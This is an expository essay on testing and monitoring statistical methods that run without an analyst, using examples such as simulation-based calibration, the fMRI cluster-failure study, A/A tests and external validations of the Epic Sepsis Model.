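# Statistical methods that run repeatedly without an expert: testing, monitoring and supervision

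## What is lost when an analysis runs without its analyst

A statistical method is a fixed procedure that turns any dataset of a given form into an estimate, a prediction or a decision. Examples include linear regression, a rule that forecasts next week's sales by averaging the last four weeks, and a neural network that scores X-rays. Most people learn a method through a case-study analysis, in which an analyst applies it to one dataset, looks at the result and revises the work until it makes sense. Hospitals, public-health agencies and web companies also run methods in production systems, where software applies the same procedure repeatedly and someone acts on the results. For example, a hospital may compute a risk score for every patient on every shift without a statistician looking at the data first.

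A production system uses the same formula as an analyst, but it lacks the other work an analyst does when applying it. Analysts rarely write that work down, so nobody can simply copy it into the software.

### The work that leaves no record

In *What is the Best Way to Analyze Data?*, Peng (2013), a biostatistician, asked how much of a kind of analysis he knew well a computer could do alone. He chose studies of whether more people in a city die on days when air pollution rises, or in the few days after. Researchers had published hundreds of them. Peng split the work into exploring the data, fitting the model, choosing what to adjust for, re-running the analysis under other assumptions, and reporting. Software already did the fitting, and he thought most of the rest could be automated too, except the exploring. That step requires someone to look for missing days and perhaps call the analysis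 off if there are too many, find the few very polluted days that could dominate the fit, and decide whether to take logarithms. Re-running the analysis also requires judgment, and Peng was "not sure" how much change in the pollution coefficient would be too much when the outliers were removed.

Much of an analyst's work is noticing unexpected numbers. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, tried the Automatic Statistician, a website that modelled the last column of an uploaded table from the other columns and wrote up the result. He uploaded data he had used in a textbook, from a survey of households in Bangladesh, where some wells contained arsenic. The program returned a six-page report that he thought looked pretty good. He then fitted the same file himself to see why the program had kept only one predictor, and noticed that the file had 6,498 rows where his book had 3,020.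 He wondered whether he had written the data into the file twice. A regression still runs on duplicated rows, but its standard errors come out too small. A reader who repeated the exercise had added case numbers as the last column of the table, so the program produced a full report on predicting the case number.

An odd value may also be genuine. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026) mentions a data-cleaning demonstration in which the user could keep extreme flight delays as real observations; a routine that trims outliers would have deleted them. People who clean data also make this mistake. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) warns that they judge a record by how closely it resembles a typical one, and so may flag or alter rare but valid values. A rule copied from their decisions would repeat the error in every dataset it processed.

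Analysts also notice when a computation has failed, which can happen even with a sound model. In a dose-response experiment on 20 rats, the fit succeeded on the real data but failed on some simulated copies. Analysts also change the model when needed. Experts who reviewed the output of CellVoyager, an AI agent for biological data, asked it to compare donors instead of cells, since thousands of cells from a handful of people are not thousands of independent observations. Analysts sometimes decline to answer, which a script does only if somebody has programmed it to.

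Little of an analyst's checking and judgment is published. Zhang and Peng (2025) point out in *Inside Out* that analysts' checks are informal and hard to trace, and that published code shows the final decisions but not the doubts that led to them. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) list in *Statistical Workflow* the rules for excluding data and the computational settings among the steps that readers usually don't see.

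Such decisions can matter a good deal. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein, Portner and McCarthy (2025) had 146 research teams estimate the same effect three times. The effect was how far DACA, an American programme that gave some young undocumented immigrants permission to work, raised the chance that those it covered worked full-time. When the teams made most of the choices themselves, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points, and some estimates lay far outside that range. When the organisers prescribed whom to compare with whom, the span rose to 4.0 points, largely because some teams did not follow the instructions. When the organisers also provided a cleaned dataset, it fell to 2.4. Huntington-Klein and colleagues report that the fall in the variance of the estimates was not statistically significant, so that last step is only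 suggestive. The sample sizes converged more clearly, with the middle half spanning a range of 295,187 people in the first round and effectively zero in the last.

### The problems a guarantee refers to

A method's good properties describe how it performs over many uses. A single 90% confidence interval either contains the true value or doesn't, and the 90% is how often intervals made this way contain it. Gelman and colleagues say that such a property implies a "reference set" of problems on which people will use the procedure. In Bayesian statistics, the prior, which is the starting probability distribution over the unknown quantity, plays the same role. Gelman (2020) interprets it as the distribution of true values among all the problems someone might apply the model to.

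The problems in the series need not resemble one another. Berger (2023), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, recalls that Jerzy Neyman, who invented the confidence interval, had in mind repeated use on differing real problems, where textbooks tend to imagine one problem repeated for ever. Let θᵢ be the true value in problem i, and 1 − αᵢ the confidence that the method reports there. Berger's requirement is that

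(1/N) Σ (1 − αᵢ) − (number of intervals that contain their θᵢ) / N → 0 as N grows.

If every interval has its stated coverage in its own problem, then by the law of large numbers the proportion of intervals that contain the truth approaches the average stated confidence, however varied the problems and confidence levels. If the method's assumptions fail in the same direction in many problems, the departures from the stated coverage no longer cancel. Berger imagines a program, used by many people, that reports 90% confidence on average while only 70% of its intervals contain the truth. He calls it very misleading, and no single user could tell. A sound program's interval would contain the truth on a given dataset with probability 0.9 and this program's with probability 0.7, so one success favours the sound program by a factor of less than 1.3.

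Zhang and Peng tried out automated checks on a simple regression of daily deaths on fine airborne particles and temperature. From earlier research, they expected a particle coefficient between 0 and 0.005. In New York, with data from 1992 to 2000, it was 0.0022. They then ran the same regression on 39 other large American metropolitan areas. In eight of them, including Atlanta and Austin, the coefficient was negative, which read literally means fewer deaths on dirtier days. The code had run without errors, and the New York result gave no reason to expect negative estimates elsewhere. Zhang and Peng do not call the eight estimates wrong: other studies have found negative ones, the model was deliberately simple, and their test did not account for the estimates' uncertainty. But an analyst with only Austin's data would have stopped to investigate the negative estimate, while a loop over forty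 cities records it and continues.

Statisticians seldom say which problems they have in mind. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, complain that the choices behind a reference set often go unexplained. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) proposes that studies comparing methods partly address this with a protocol that states the number of datasets and the criteria for including and excluding them.

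### Defaults and their critics

People have long argued over whether to automate statistical analysis at all, and Gelman mostly favors it. He observed in *how do we choose our default methods* (2013) that statisticians could in theory choose the best method afresh for each problem, but in practice they settle on defaults and recommend them to others. Gelman (2023), in *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms; division of labor*, calls statistics "the science of defaults" and describes a method as a kind of unfinished algorithm that people can apply without meeting its inventor. On this view a method succeeds when people can use it automatically. Push-button regression, for example, spares researchers the matrix algebra so that they can concentrate on the model. His earlier post on the 2012 US presidential election, *Choose your default, or your default will choose you*,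 argued that forecasters who ignored the standard baseline, built on economic and political "fundamentals", were relying on some other baseline, typically one with less theory or evidence behind it.

Jeff Leek wanted automation for nearly the opposite reason. He distrusted what people do with their freedom, and thought user-friendly software lets them slice the data until something turns out significant. *Repost: A deterministic statistical machine* (Leek, 2014) describes a web service to prevent this. The user uploads a dataset and states a question, such as whether Y is related to X, and the question alone determines the method. The machine runs a preset list of checks for outliers, confounders and missing data, then publishes its report at once. Anyone who kept altering the data to get a better answer would leave a public trail of attempts. In 2012 Leek had asked Google for a small grant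 to study the idea, but he did not get it.

Readers who replied to Gelman's 2023 post made the case against automating statistical analysis. One held that statistics should give scientists a toolkit for thinking about their problem, and that automating the choice of tools leads to methods that don't fit the problem or don't mean what the scientist thinks they mean. Another, a data scientist in industry, reported that colleagues pick methods by how easily they can import the package, and named a popular forecasting tool that he said did badly in accuracy comparisons. Because the tool was easy to use, people had not asked whether it worked. A third, who co-wrote *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, granted that automation is needed, partly for reproducibility, but argued that any automated method will ignore the particulars of the situation where people apply it.

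The results from the 146 teams partly support Leek, because free choice did lead them to different answers. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since a machine could make the same mistake every time. I think the two sides are also worried about different abilities of the analyst.

An analysis that runs without its analyst loses two of the analyst's abilities. The first is the ability to choose again after seeing the answer, which Leek's machine removes on purpose. The second is the ability to recognize that a dataset is not the sort the method was built for, which the machine also removes, except where someone foresaw the problem and added a check for it. *Statistical Leadership of What?* (Gorst-Rasmussen, 2026), by a statistician at the drug company Novo Nordisk, makes the same point about AI systems that do statistical work. If a system is right 99% of the time in a test, that figure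 describes only the cases in the test. Someone still has to judge whether the next study is ordinary enough to rely on the system, and take responsibility for that judgment.

### How new data can depart from the old

"Ordinary enough" means close enough to the reference data, the data used to validate the method. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the reference data and that of the incoming data. A shift that develops over time within one stream is called drift. If x is the inputs and y is the outcome (the true answer for a case), then P(x) is the distribution of the inputs, P(y|x) is the chance of each outcome given the inputs, and P(y) is the overall frequency of the outcome.

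A hypothetical clinic predicts flu (y) from fever (x). Among the 1,000 patients in its reference data, 180 had a fever, and 90 of those had flu. Of the 820 without a fever, 10 had flu. The method therefore estimates a 50% chance of flu for a patient with a fever and about 1% for anyone else.

| Situation | Recorded fever, P(x) | Flu among those recorded as feverish, P(y given x) | Flu overall, P(y) |
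|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 18% | 50% | 10% |
| Local doctors refer more feverish patients | 36% | 50% | 19% |
| Another virus displaces half the flu | 18% | 25% | 5% |
| An epidemic doubles the flu | 26% | 69% | 20% |
| Thermometers switch to Fahrenheit | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The extra referrals cause an input shift, in which P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Flu becomes almost twice as common in the clinic, but a patient with a fever still has a 50% chance of having it. A more flexible model could do worse here if the reference data contained few patients like the new ones. The second virus causes a relation shift, a change in P(y|x). The number of patients with a fever stays the same, so counting fevers would not detect the shift, but the method still gives each of them a 50% chance of flu when the true figure is now 25%.

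In the epidemic, flu becomes more common, but 90% of flu patients still run a fever, as do 10% of the others. With flu now at 20% of patients, Bayes' rule gives a feverish patient's chance of having it as 0.9 × 0.20 / 0.26, or 69%. P(x) and P(y|x) have both changed only because flu is more common, so someone who knew its new frequency could correct the method without refitting the rest. A change in P(y) alone does not identify the cause, since P(y) rose just as much with the referrals, when the method needed no correction.

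The thermometer problem is different because it is a fault in the data pipeline, the chain of steps that carries data to the method. The software still counts any reading above 38 as a fever, but the thermometers now report Fahrenheit, and a healthy person measures about 98 degrees on that scale. Every patient therefore gets a 50% chance of flu. In the stored data this looks like a large shift in both the inputs and the relation, although the patients have not changed. The remedy is to convert the unit. Refitting the method to the faulty readings would throw away the information in the temperatures, and the refitted version would fail once somebody fixed the thermometers.

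### Outcomes that come late or never

On the day a patient walks in, the clinic can fill in only the first column of that table, because the others need the outcome. If the laboratory takes three days, the newest error rate the clinic can compute describes patients from three days ago. A lender waits much longer. A borrower can default on a five-year loan in the second month, but unless he repays early, he takes five years to finish repaying it. The first outcomes therefore make a new group of loans look worse than it is.

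Some outcomes never reach the software, and the missing ones are rarely a random sample. Suppose the clinic's doctors test every feverish patient and one in ten of the rest. They would test 262 people from the reference group and find 91 cases of flu, a rate of 35% when the true rate is 10%. The rate among feverish patients would still be 50%, because the doctors chose whom to test by fever alone. If they also considered how ill a patient looked, and the software had no record of that, even this figure could be wrong.

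Berger's comparison of reported confidence with actual success works only if we eventually learn the truth, as we do with his example of future stock prices. For many estimates, such as the effect of airborne particles on deaths in Austin, we never do. To count a method's errors in these cases, someone has to build datasets around an answer chosen beforehand.

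## Testing the method on data whose answer is known

People usually simulate such datasets. They choose the true values, generate data from them, run the whole procedure as the production system would, and repeat this many times while counting the failures. Failures include intervals that miss the true value and fits that never converge. Gelman and colleagues regard recovering the true values under these ideal conditions as a minimum requirement for any method. Their example is the experiment on 20 rats mentioned earlier.

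### Twenty rats

Each of four doses of a toxin went to five rats. The model is a logistic regression, in which the chance of death at log dose x is

Pr(death) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx))).

Here a sets the chance of death at x = 0 and b sets how steeply that chance rises with the dose. Gelman and colleagues began with flat priors, which treat every value of a and b as equally plausible. They used the program Stan to compute the posterior, the probability distribution over a and b given the data. The estimates were a = 1.2 and b = 10.5, and the fitted curve was close to the observed death rates. An analyst with only this dataset could reasonably have accepted the fit.

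They then simulated new deaths, treating those estimates as the true values. For the first simulated dataset, the 90% intervals for both a and b contained the true values. But when they repeated the simulation and fit in a loop, one fit put b at about 95,000, and a convergence diagnostic, which compares separate runs of the same computation, showed that the runs disagreed. The last column of the table gives the simulated deaths used in that fit.

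| Log dose | Deaths among 5 rats (real) | Chance of death at a = 1.2, b = 10.5 | Deaths among 5 rats (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.86 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| −0.30 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 3 | 0.66 | 3 |
| 0.73 | 5 | 0.9999 | 5 |

In the simulated data, no rats died at the two lower doses, some but not all died at the third, and all died at the highest. Among rising curves that pass through 60% at the third dose, a steeper one always fits better, because it comes closer to 0 at the two lower doses and closer to 1 at the highest. So no finite slope is best, a situation statisticians call separation. Under a flat prior, the posterior is then improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite and cannot be rescaled to one. This does not happen with the real data, because one rat died at the second dose while two survived the third, which rules out a vertical curve.

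Gelman and colleagues say only that the computation fails "occasionally", but the fitted probabilities are enough to calculate a rate. A proper posterior needs overlap, which here means at least one death at a lower dose than some survivor received. The chance that nobody dies at the second dose is (1 − 0.1246)⁵ = 0.514, and the chance that nobody survives the third is 0.6626⁵ = 0.128. The chance of overlap between those two doses is therefore (1 − 0.514) × (1 − 0.128) = 0.424. Deaths at the lowest dose and survivors at the highest are rare, and allowing for them raises the figure only to 0.425. So about 57% of repeated datasets have no proper posterior, which is much more than "occasionally" suggests. The dataset that made the fit fail is the most likely single result, with a probability of 17%, against 12% for the one that the experimenters got.

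That rate depends on the assumed true values and the number of rats. With a = 0.6 and b = 6.4, the same calculation gives about 33%, and with 50 rats at each dose and the original slope, it gives about one dataset in 800. This is why Gelman and colleagues suggest varying the true values, the doses and the number of rats until the procedure fails, if the method is meant for others to use.

They replaced the flat priors with normal(0, 5) distributions, which are bell curves centered on zero with a standard deviation of 5, and required b to be positive, since a toxin should kill more rats at higher doses. They judged a slope of 10 barely plausible, because it would mean that multiplying the dose by 2.7 could raise the chance of death from 1% to 99%. With these priors, every possible dataset gives a proper posterior.

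The repair also changes the answer on the real data, where the estimates of (a, b) move from (1.2, 10.5) to (0.6, 6.4). The slope b drops by almost 40% because 20 rats provide so little information about it that the estimate depends heavily on the prior. This had little effect on the quantity regulators wanted, the dose that kills half the rats. On the log scale that dose is −a/b, which goes from −0.11 to −0.09 when calculated from the point estimates, a change of about 2% in the dose itself. Gelman and colleagues could still assign the toxin to its category under Swiss poison rules with confidence. The repair would matter more to a laboratory that ran the same code on a thousand chemicals and ranked them by slope. The new prior gives slopes above 10 a probability of less than 5%, so small experiments would underestimate the steepest slopes.

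### Simulation-based calibration

With flat priors there was no distribution from which to draw the true values, so Gelman and colleagues had to fix them. That limits what the test can show. A Bayesian 90% interval need not contain any particular fixed value 90% of the time. Its guarantee is an average over true values drawn from the prior, and a proper prior makes it possible to test that average directly. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) sets out the procedure:

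1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset y from the model, using θ*.
3. Fit the model to y and take L independent draws from the posterior that the software computes.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the software computes the posterior correctly, all L + 1 ranks are equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. Because p(θ*) p(y|θ*) = p(y) p(θ*|y), drawing the true value and then the data gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data and then a value from its posterior. Given y, θ* is therefore one more draw from the distribution that produced the other L, and it is equally likely to land anywhere among them. If the computed posterior is too narrow, θ* falls outside the range of the draws too often and the ranks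 pile up at both ends. If the software overestimates θ, they pile up at the low end.

A flat histogram does not guarantee a correct posterior. Suppose a bug makes the software ignore the data and return draws from the prior. The true value is also a draw from the prior, so its rank is uniform and the software passes. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) works out, for simple models, which wrong posteriors can pass, and the answer depends on the quantity ranked. Ranking the draws by how probable they make the simulated data can catch this bug, because the value that generated the data will usually make that data more probable than a random draw from the prior would.

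Each parameter gets its own histogram, which becomes a problem in models with many parameters. Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, point out that this makes interactions between parameters hard to examine and creates a multiple-testing problem. They instead train a classifier on the simulations. If it can distinguish the true values from the software's draws, the computation is inaccurate, and the classifier's accuracy gives a measure of the error.

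None of these versions tests whether the model's assumptions hold for real data, because the same model both generates the data and fits them. If rats from one litter tended to live or die together, real death counts would vary more than the logistic model allows, but simulation-based calibration of that model would still give flat histograms.

One way round this is to simulate from a different model than the one being fitted. *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy* (2024) does this to compare how far the ranks from several fitted models depart from uniform when the assumptions are wrong. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) tests methods designed for simulators that misdescribe the data, using 1,000 pairs of parameters and data with 500 posterior draws for each. In a simple Gaussian problem, methods that could learn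 from 1,000 calibration pairs produced nearly uniform ranks, while those trained only on simulations did not. No method produced nearly uniform ranks in a wind-tunnel problem. Such tests are worth running, but they cover only the departures from the fitted model that somebody thought to include.

### Real data with no effect in them

Real data contain noise that a researcher might not think to simulate. If the researcher also knows that the true effect is zero, every discovery is false. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, used this idea to test the three most common software packages for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen in the brain.

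An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. Researchers usually look for clusters of active voxels. The software first keeps the voxels whose p-values fall below a cluster-defining threshold, often 0.01 or 0.001. It then marks a group of adjoining voxels as significant if the group is larger than chance would likely produce. The packages' target familywise error rate was 5%, meaning that if there is no real effect, no more than one analysis in 20 should report any significant cluster anywhere in the brain.

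Eklund and his co-authors took scans of 499 healthy people at rest in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu. They made up the timing of a task and analyzed the scans as if the people had been doing it. In some analyses they tested whether a random group of people showed activity, and in others they compared two random groups. They ran 1,000 analyses for each combination of settings, about 3 million in all. For comparison, they ran a permutation test, which relabels the data at random many times to find out how large clusters get by chance.

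Tests of single voxels kept false positives below the stated rate, but researchers seldom use them with this kind of correction because they miss too much real activity. The cluster tests failed, and in the worst setting 70% of the analyses found activity in response to the imaginary task. Their formulas assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls off with distance along a Gaussian curve, and that the images are equally smooth all over the brain. In real scans the correlation has a much longer tail, so chance produces bigger clusters than the formulas predict. Simulated scans with Gaussian noise would not have revealed this fault, because they would have been based on the same assumption.

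The study attracted a lot of press coverage, partly because it claimed that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". That figure was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature. The authors asked the journal for a correction. The journal first declined, on the grounds that they were correcting an interpretation and not a fact, but later agreed to publish it. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols wrote that he regretted the number. By his rough estimate, about 3,500 papers had used the cluster test with the 0.01 threshold, and how far each could be trusted depended on how strong its effects were. Another 13,000 had made no correction for multiple testing.

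Critics also disputed how bad the error rates were. In April 2017, Brown and Behrmann's *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* introduced an exchange of letters. Cox and colleagues, who maintain the package AFNI, objected to the emphasis on 70%. By their reading, most rates lay between 20% and 40% with the 0.01 threshold and between 5% and 15% with 0.001. They also showed that a 15-year-old bug in AFNI, which newspapers had emphasized, had little effect. Eklund and his co-authors conceded that quoting the highest rate had given too pessimistic a view, and they agreed about the bug. In their example, fixing it lowered the rate at the 0.01 threshold only from 31.0% to 27.1%.

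Other critics questioned how new or general the finding was. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston replied that cluster tests fail only when the cluster-defining threshold is lenient, and that this was well known. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the results also depend heavily on the resolution to which the software resamples the images, and that the study had used the default resolution.

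These replies narrow the finding, but many users were running the lenient threshold, whatever specialists knew about its fault. It was the default in the package FSL. In a sample of published studies that Nichols tabulated, 44 of the 68 that used FSL had exactly that threshold, compared with 20 of the 298 that used SPM, another of the packages.

A more basic objection was that the resting scans might contain real effects. The analysis assigned everyone the same imaginary task with the same timing, so the "false" positives might reflect something people really did in common at those times. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) repeated the test with two imaginary tasks and with different random timings for each person, and the error rates did not improve.

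However, Eklund and colleagues did find a real signal in the supposedly empty data. The permutation test had worked well for comparing two groups, but in some cases it gave too many false positives when testing a single group, especially on the Oulu scans. They traced this to artifacts, notably around a large vein at the top of the brain. The vein is in the same place in everyone, and its signal sometimes happened to line up with the imaginary task. Comparing two groups cancels this signal out. For single groups, they had to clean the scans with a program that removes artifacts, retrain that program for Oulu, and test for decreases as well as increases in activity to bring the false positive rate down to about 5%.

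The same follow-up shows that requiring stronger evidence is not enough. Lowering the significance level from 5% to 1% should cut false positives by four-fifths, but with the standard formulas it cut them by only about 30%, because the formulas were most wrong about the largest clusters.

### A/A tests

Web companies can generate data with no true effect at any time. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to two random groups of users and compares an outcome such as spending. In an A/A test, both groups see the same version, so about one test in 20 should find a difference at the 5% significance level. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) describes A/A tests as a routine way for companies to validate their experimentation systems.

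The false-positive rate can be far from the intended one. *Beyond Normality* (2025) reports that Kohavi and Longbotham found rates of up to 30% in extensive A/A tests. Skewed data are one cause. The standard test assumes that a group's average varies from sample to sample along a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when a few customers spend enormous sums, unless the groups are very large. If the two groups are the same size, their averages have the same skew, and most of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, but with a 95%/5% split the small group's skew remains.

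Estimating a method's false positive rate takes many A/A tests. If the true rate is 5%, 100 tests will usually give between one and nine false positives, so even nine would not be clear evidence of a fault. With 1,000 tests, the observed rate will usually be between 3.65% and 6.35%.

The tests also need to use the settings of real experiments. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) describes a platform whose old algorithm gave each user one random number to decide whether they entered an experiment and another to decide which version they saw. The algorithm spread users evenly over the versions when all of them entered the experiment, but not when only 10% did, because the two numbers were related. A test run only with all users in the experiment would have missed the fault.

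A perfect record in A/A tests doesn't show that a method can detect real effects, because a platform that never reported a difference would also have no false positives. To find out how many real effects a method misses, someone has to add effects of known size to the data and count how many it detects.

Some faults appear only when the change being tested has an effect. On a site that rents out rooms, a room booked by a user in one group is no longer available to users in the other. If a new page leads more people to book, the other group finds fewer rooms left and books less, so the new page looks better than it is. In an A/A test both groups see the same page, so this distortion doesn't arise. *When Does Interference Matter?* proves that, in a model of such a platform, the false-positive rate approaches its nominal level in large experiments despite the competition for rooms. The platform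 would therefore pass its A/A tests but could still overstate the benefit of a change that works.

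## Testing the method at many real sites

Real sites differ in ways that people don't think to simulate, such as how soon a nurse draws blood or which patients the local doctors refer. Finding out how well a method works despite these differences requires running it at sites that weren't involved in building it and comparing its output with the outcomes there.

For example, hundreds of American hospitals run the same commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Researchers have tested the model at many of these hospitals.

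### Holding out a whole site

Developers often test a model on a random fifth of their patients. This gives little indication of how the model will perform at a new hospital, because the training and test patients come from the same hospitals. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they already suspect sepsis. The order then predicts sepsis very well among both the training and test patients there, but it is useless as a predictor at a hospital that orders the test for everyone.

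Developers can instead leave out one site at a time. With ten hospitals, they fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on each hospital once. Every step that learns from data, including choosing the inputs and the score that triggers an alert, has to use only the nine hospitals. This gives ten results, and the spread among them matters as much as the average. If several hospitals share a laboratory or a records system, it is safer to leave out the whole group at once.

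A random split also mixes past and future patients, while a production system is only used on later ones. Developers can avoid this by training on one period and testing on a later one. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patients from January to May 2023 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals based in Boston, and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. They found no week-to-week decline in performance.

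A model's performance tends to drop more when it moves to a new place. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues cite a study by Moor and others that combined models trained on different datasets. The AUROC was 0.84 on data like the training data and 0.76 at outside sites. Adjusting the models with a little data from the new site recovered only part of the loss.

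The drop was larger in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), which took a neural network trained on American intensive-care records and applied it unchanged to eight intensive-care units in Berlin. Its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. When set to recognize 80% of the hours shortly before sepsis began, the network would have raised 0.55 alerts an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis, compared with 0.25 in the American data. A plain logistic regression, which had done worse than the network on the American data, matched or beat it in some of the Berlin tests.

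### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The model is a logistic regression with the same coefficients at every hospital. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18% of hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model's 33% was better than chance, but not by much. Only about one in eight flagged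 patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model caught, leaving 183 whom it might have helped.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives. A low threshold could explain the number of alerts, but it should also have caught most of the sepsis, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic (2021) also publicized an independent study in which the system led to faster antibiotic treatment and better patient outcomes. That study is evidence of how the alerts affect care, but it doesn't show how well the scores rank patients.

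The better explanation for the gap is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's analysis answered a less useful question, but he did not think it was wrong.

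A model trained on Epic's definition can do well by picking up signs that a doctor is already worried. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study there that supports this reading. When the researchers used only data from before any tests or treatment for sepsis, the model was no better than a coin toss. Dutta and colleagues report that its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

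### What an average says about the next hospital

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined the outside tests of version 1. Three studies supplied 11 AUROCs:

0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72, 0.72.

The pooled estimate was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.70, which lies wholly below Epic's range.

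That interval describes the average over hospitals. A hospital deciding whether to switch the model on wants to know its own AUROC, and for that it needs a prediction interval, which gives the range where the next site's result should fall. If the k results have mean m and standard deviation s, and t is the usual multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, a simple version that weights all the results equally is

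confidence interval for the average: m ± t · s / √k

prediction interval for a new site: m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k).

Here k = 11, m = 0.648, s = 0.063 and t = 2.23. The confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 0.69, close to the published one. The prediction interval runs from 0.50 to 0.79, so the model could be anywhere from useless to fairly good at the next hospital. By the same calculation, the model has about a 6% chance of reaching even 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range, at that hospital.

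With 100 hospitals and the same spread, the confidence interval would shrink to between 0.64 and 0.66, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.52 to 0.77. Someone who read only the confidence interval might think the model's performance was known almost exactly.

Meta-analyses usually report heterogeneity as I², the percentage of the variation among results that reflects real differences between sites instead of sampling error. I² was 99.7% for version 1, but that doesn't by itself show a large spread between hospitals, because I² also rises with the number of patients per site. With samples this large, a standard deviation of 0.01 between hospitals, which hardly anyone would care about, would still give an I² of around 90%. The prediction interval is more useful because it is in the same units as the AUROC.

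It does assume that the next hospital resembles a random draw from those already tested. Nine of the 11 results came from one hospital network and the other two from Michigan, so even 0.50 to 0.79 may be too narrow for a hospital elsewhere. The spread among the nine hospitals may be partly due to differences in their patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, had sepsis rates of 12%, while none of the others exceeded 8.2%.

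### A second version, tuned to each hospital

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, some months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Version 2, released in 2022, uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of the regression. Its developers trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ failure. Each health system can also tune it on its own records, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 visits.

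Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested tuned copies of the model on 227,091 visits in four health systems, just after each system started using version 2. To compare results across systems, they found the cutoff score that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | AUROC | Visits without sepsis that trigger an alert | Positive predictive value |
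|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one, version 1, at every site and on every measure. But the gain is smaller than a comparison with the 2021 score of 0.63 would suggest, because version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

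A higher AUROC does not guarantee a higher positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, yet a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Even the 60% is on the high side, because Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, when Version 2 gives no reliable score without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the threshold of 14 catches about 42% of Michigan's sepsis.

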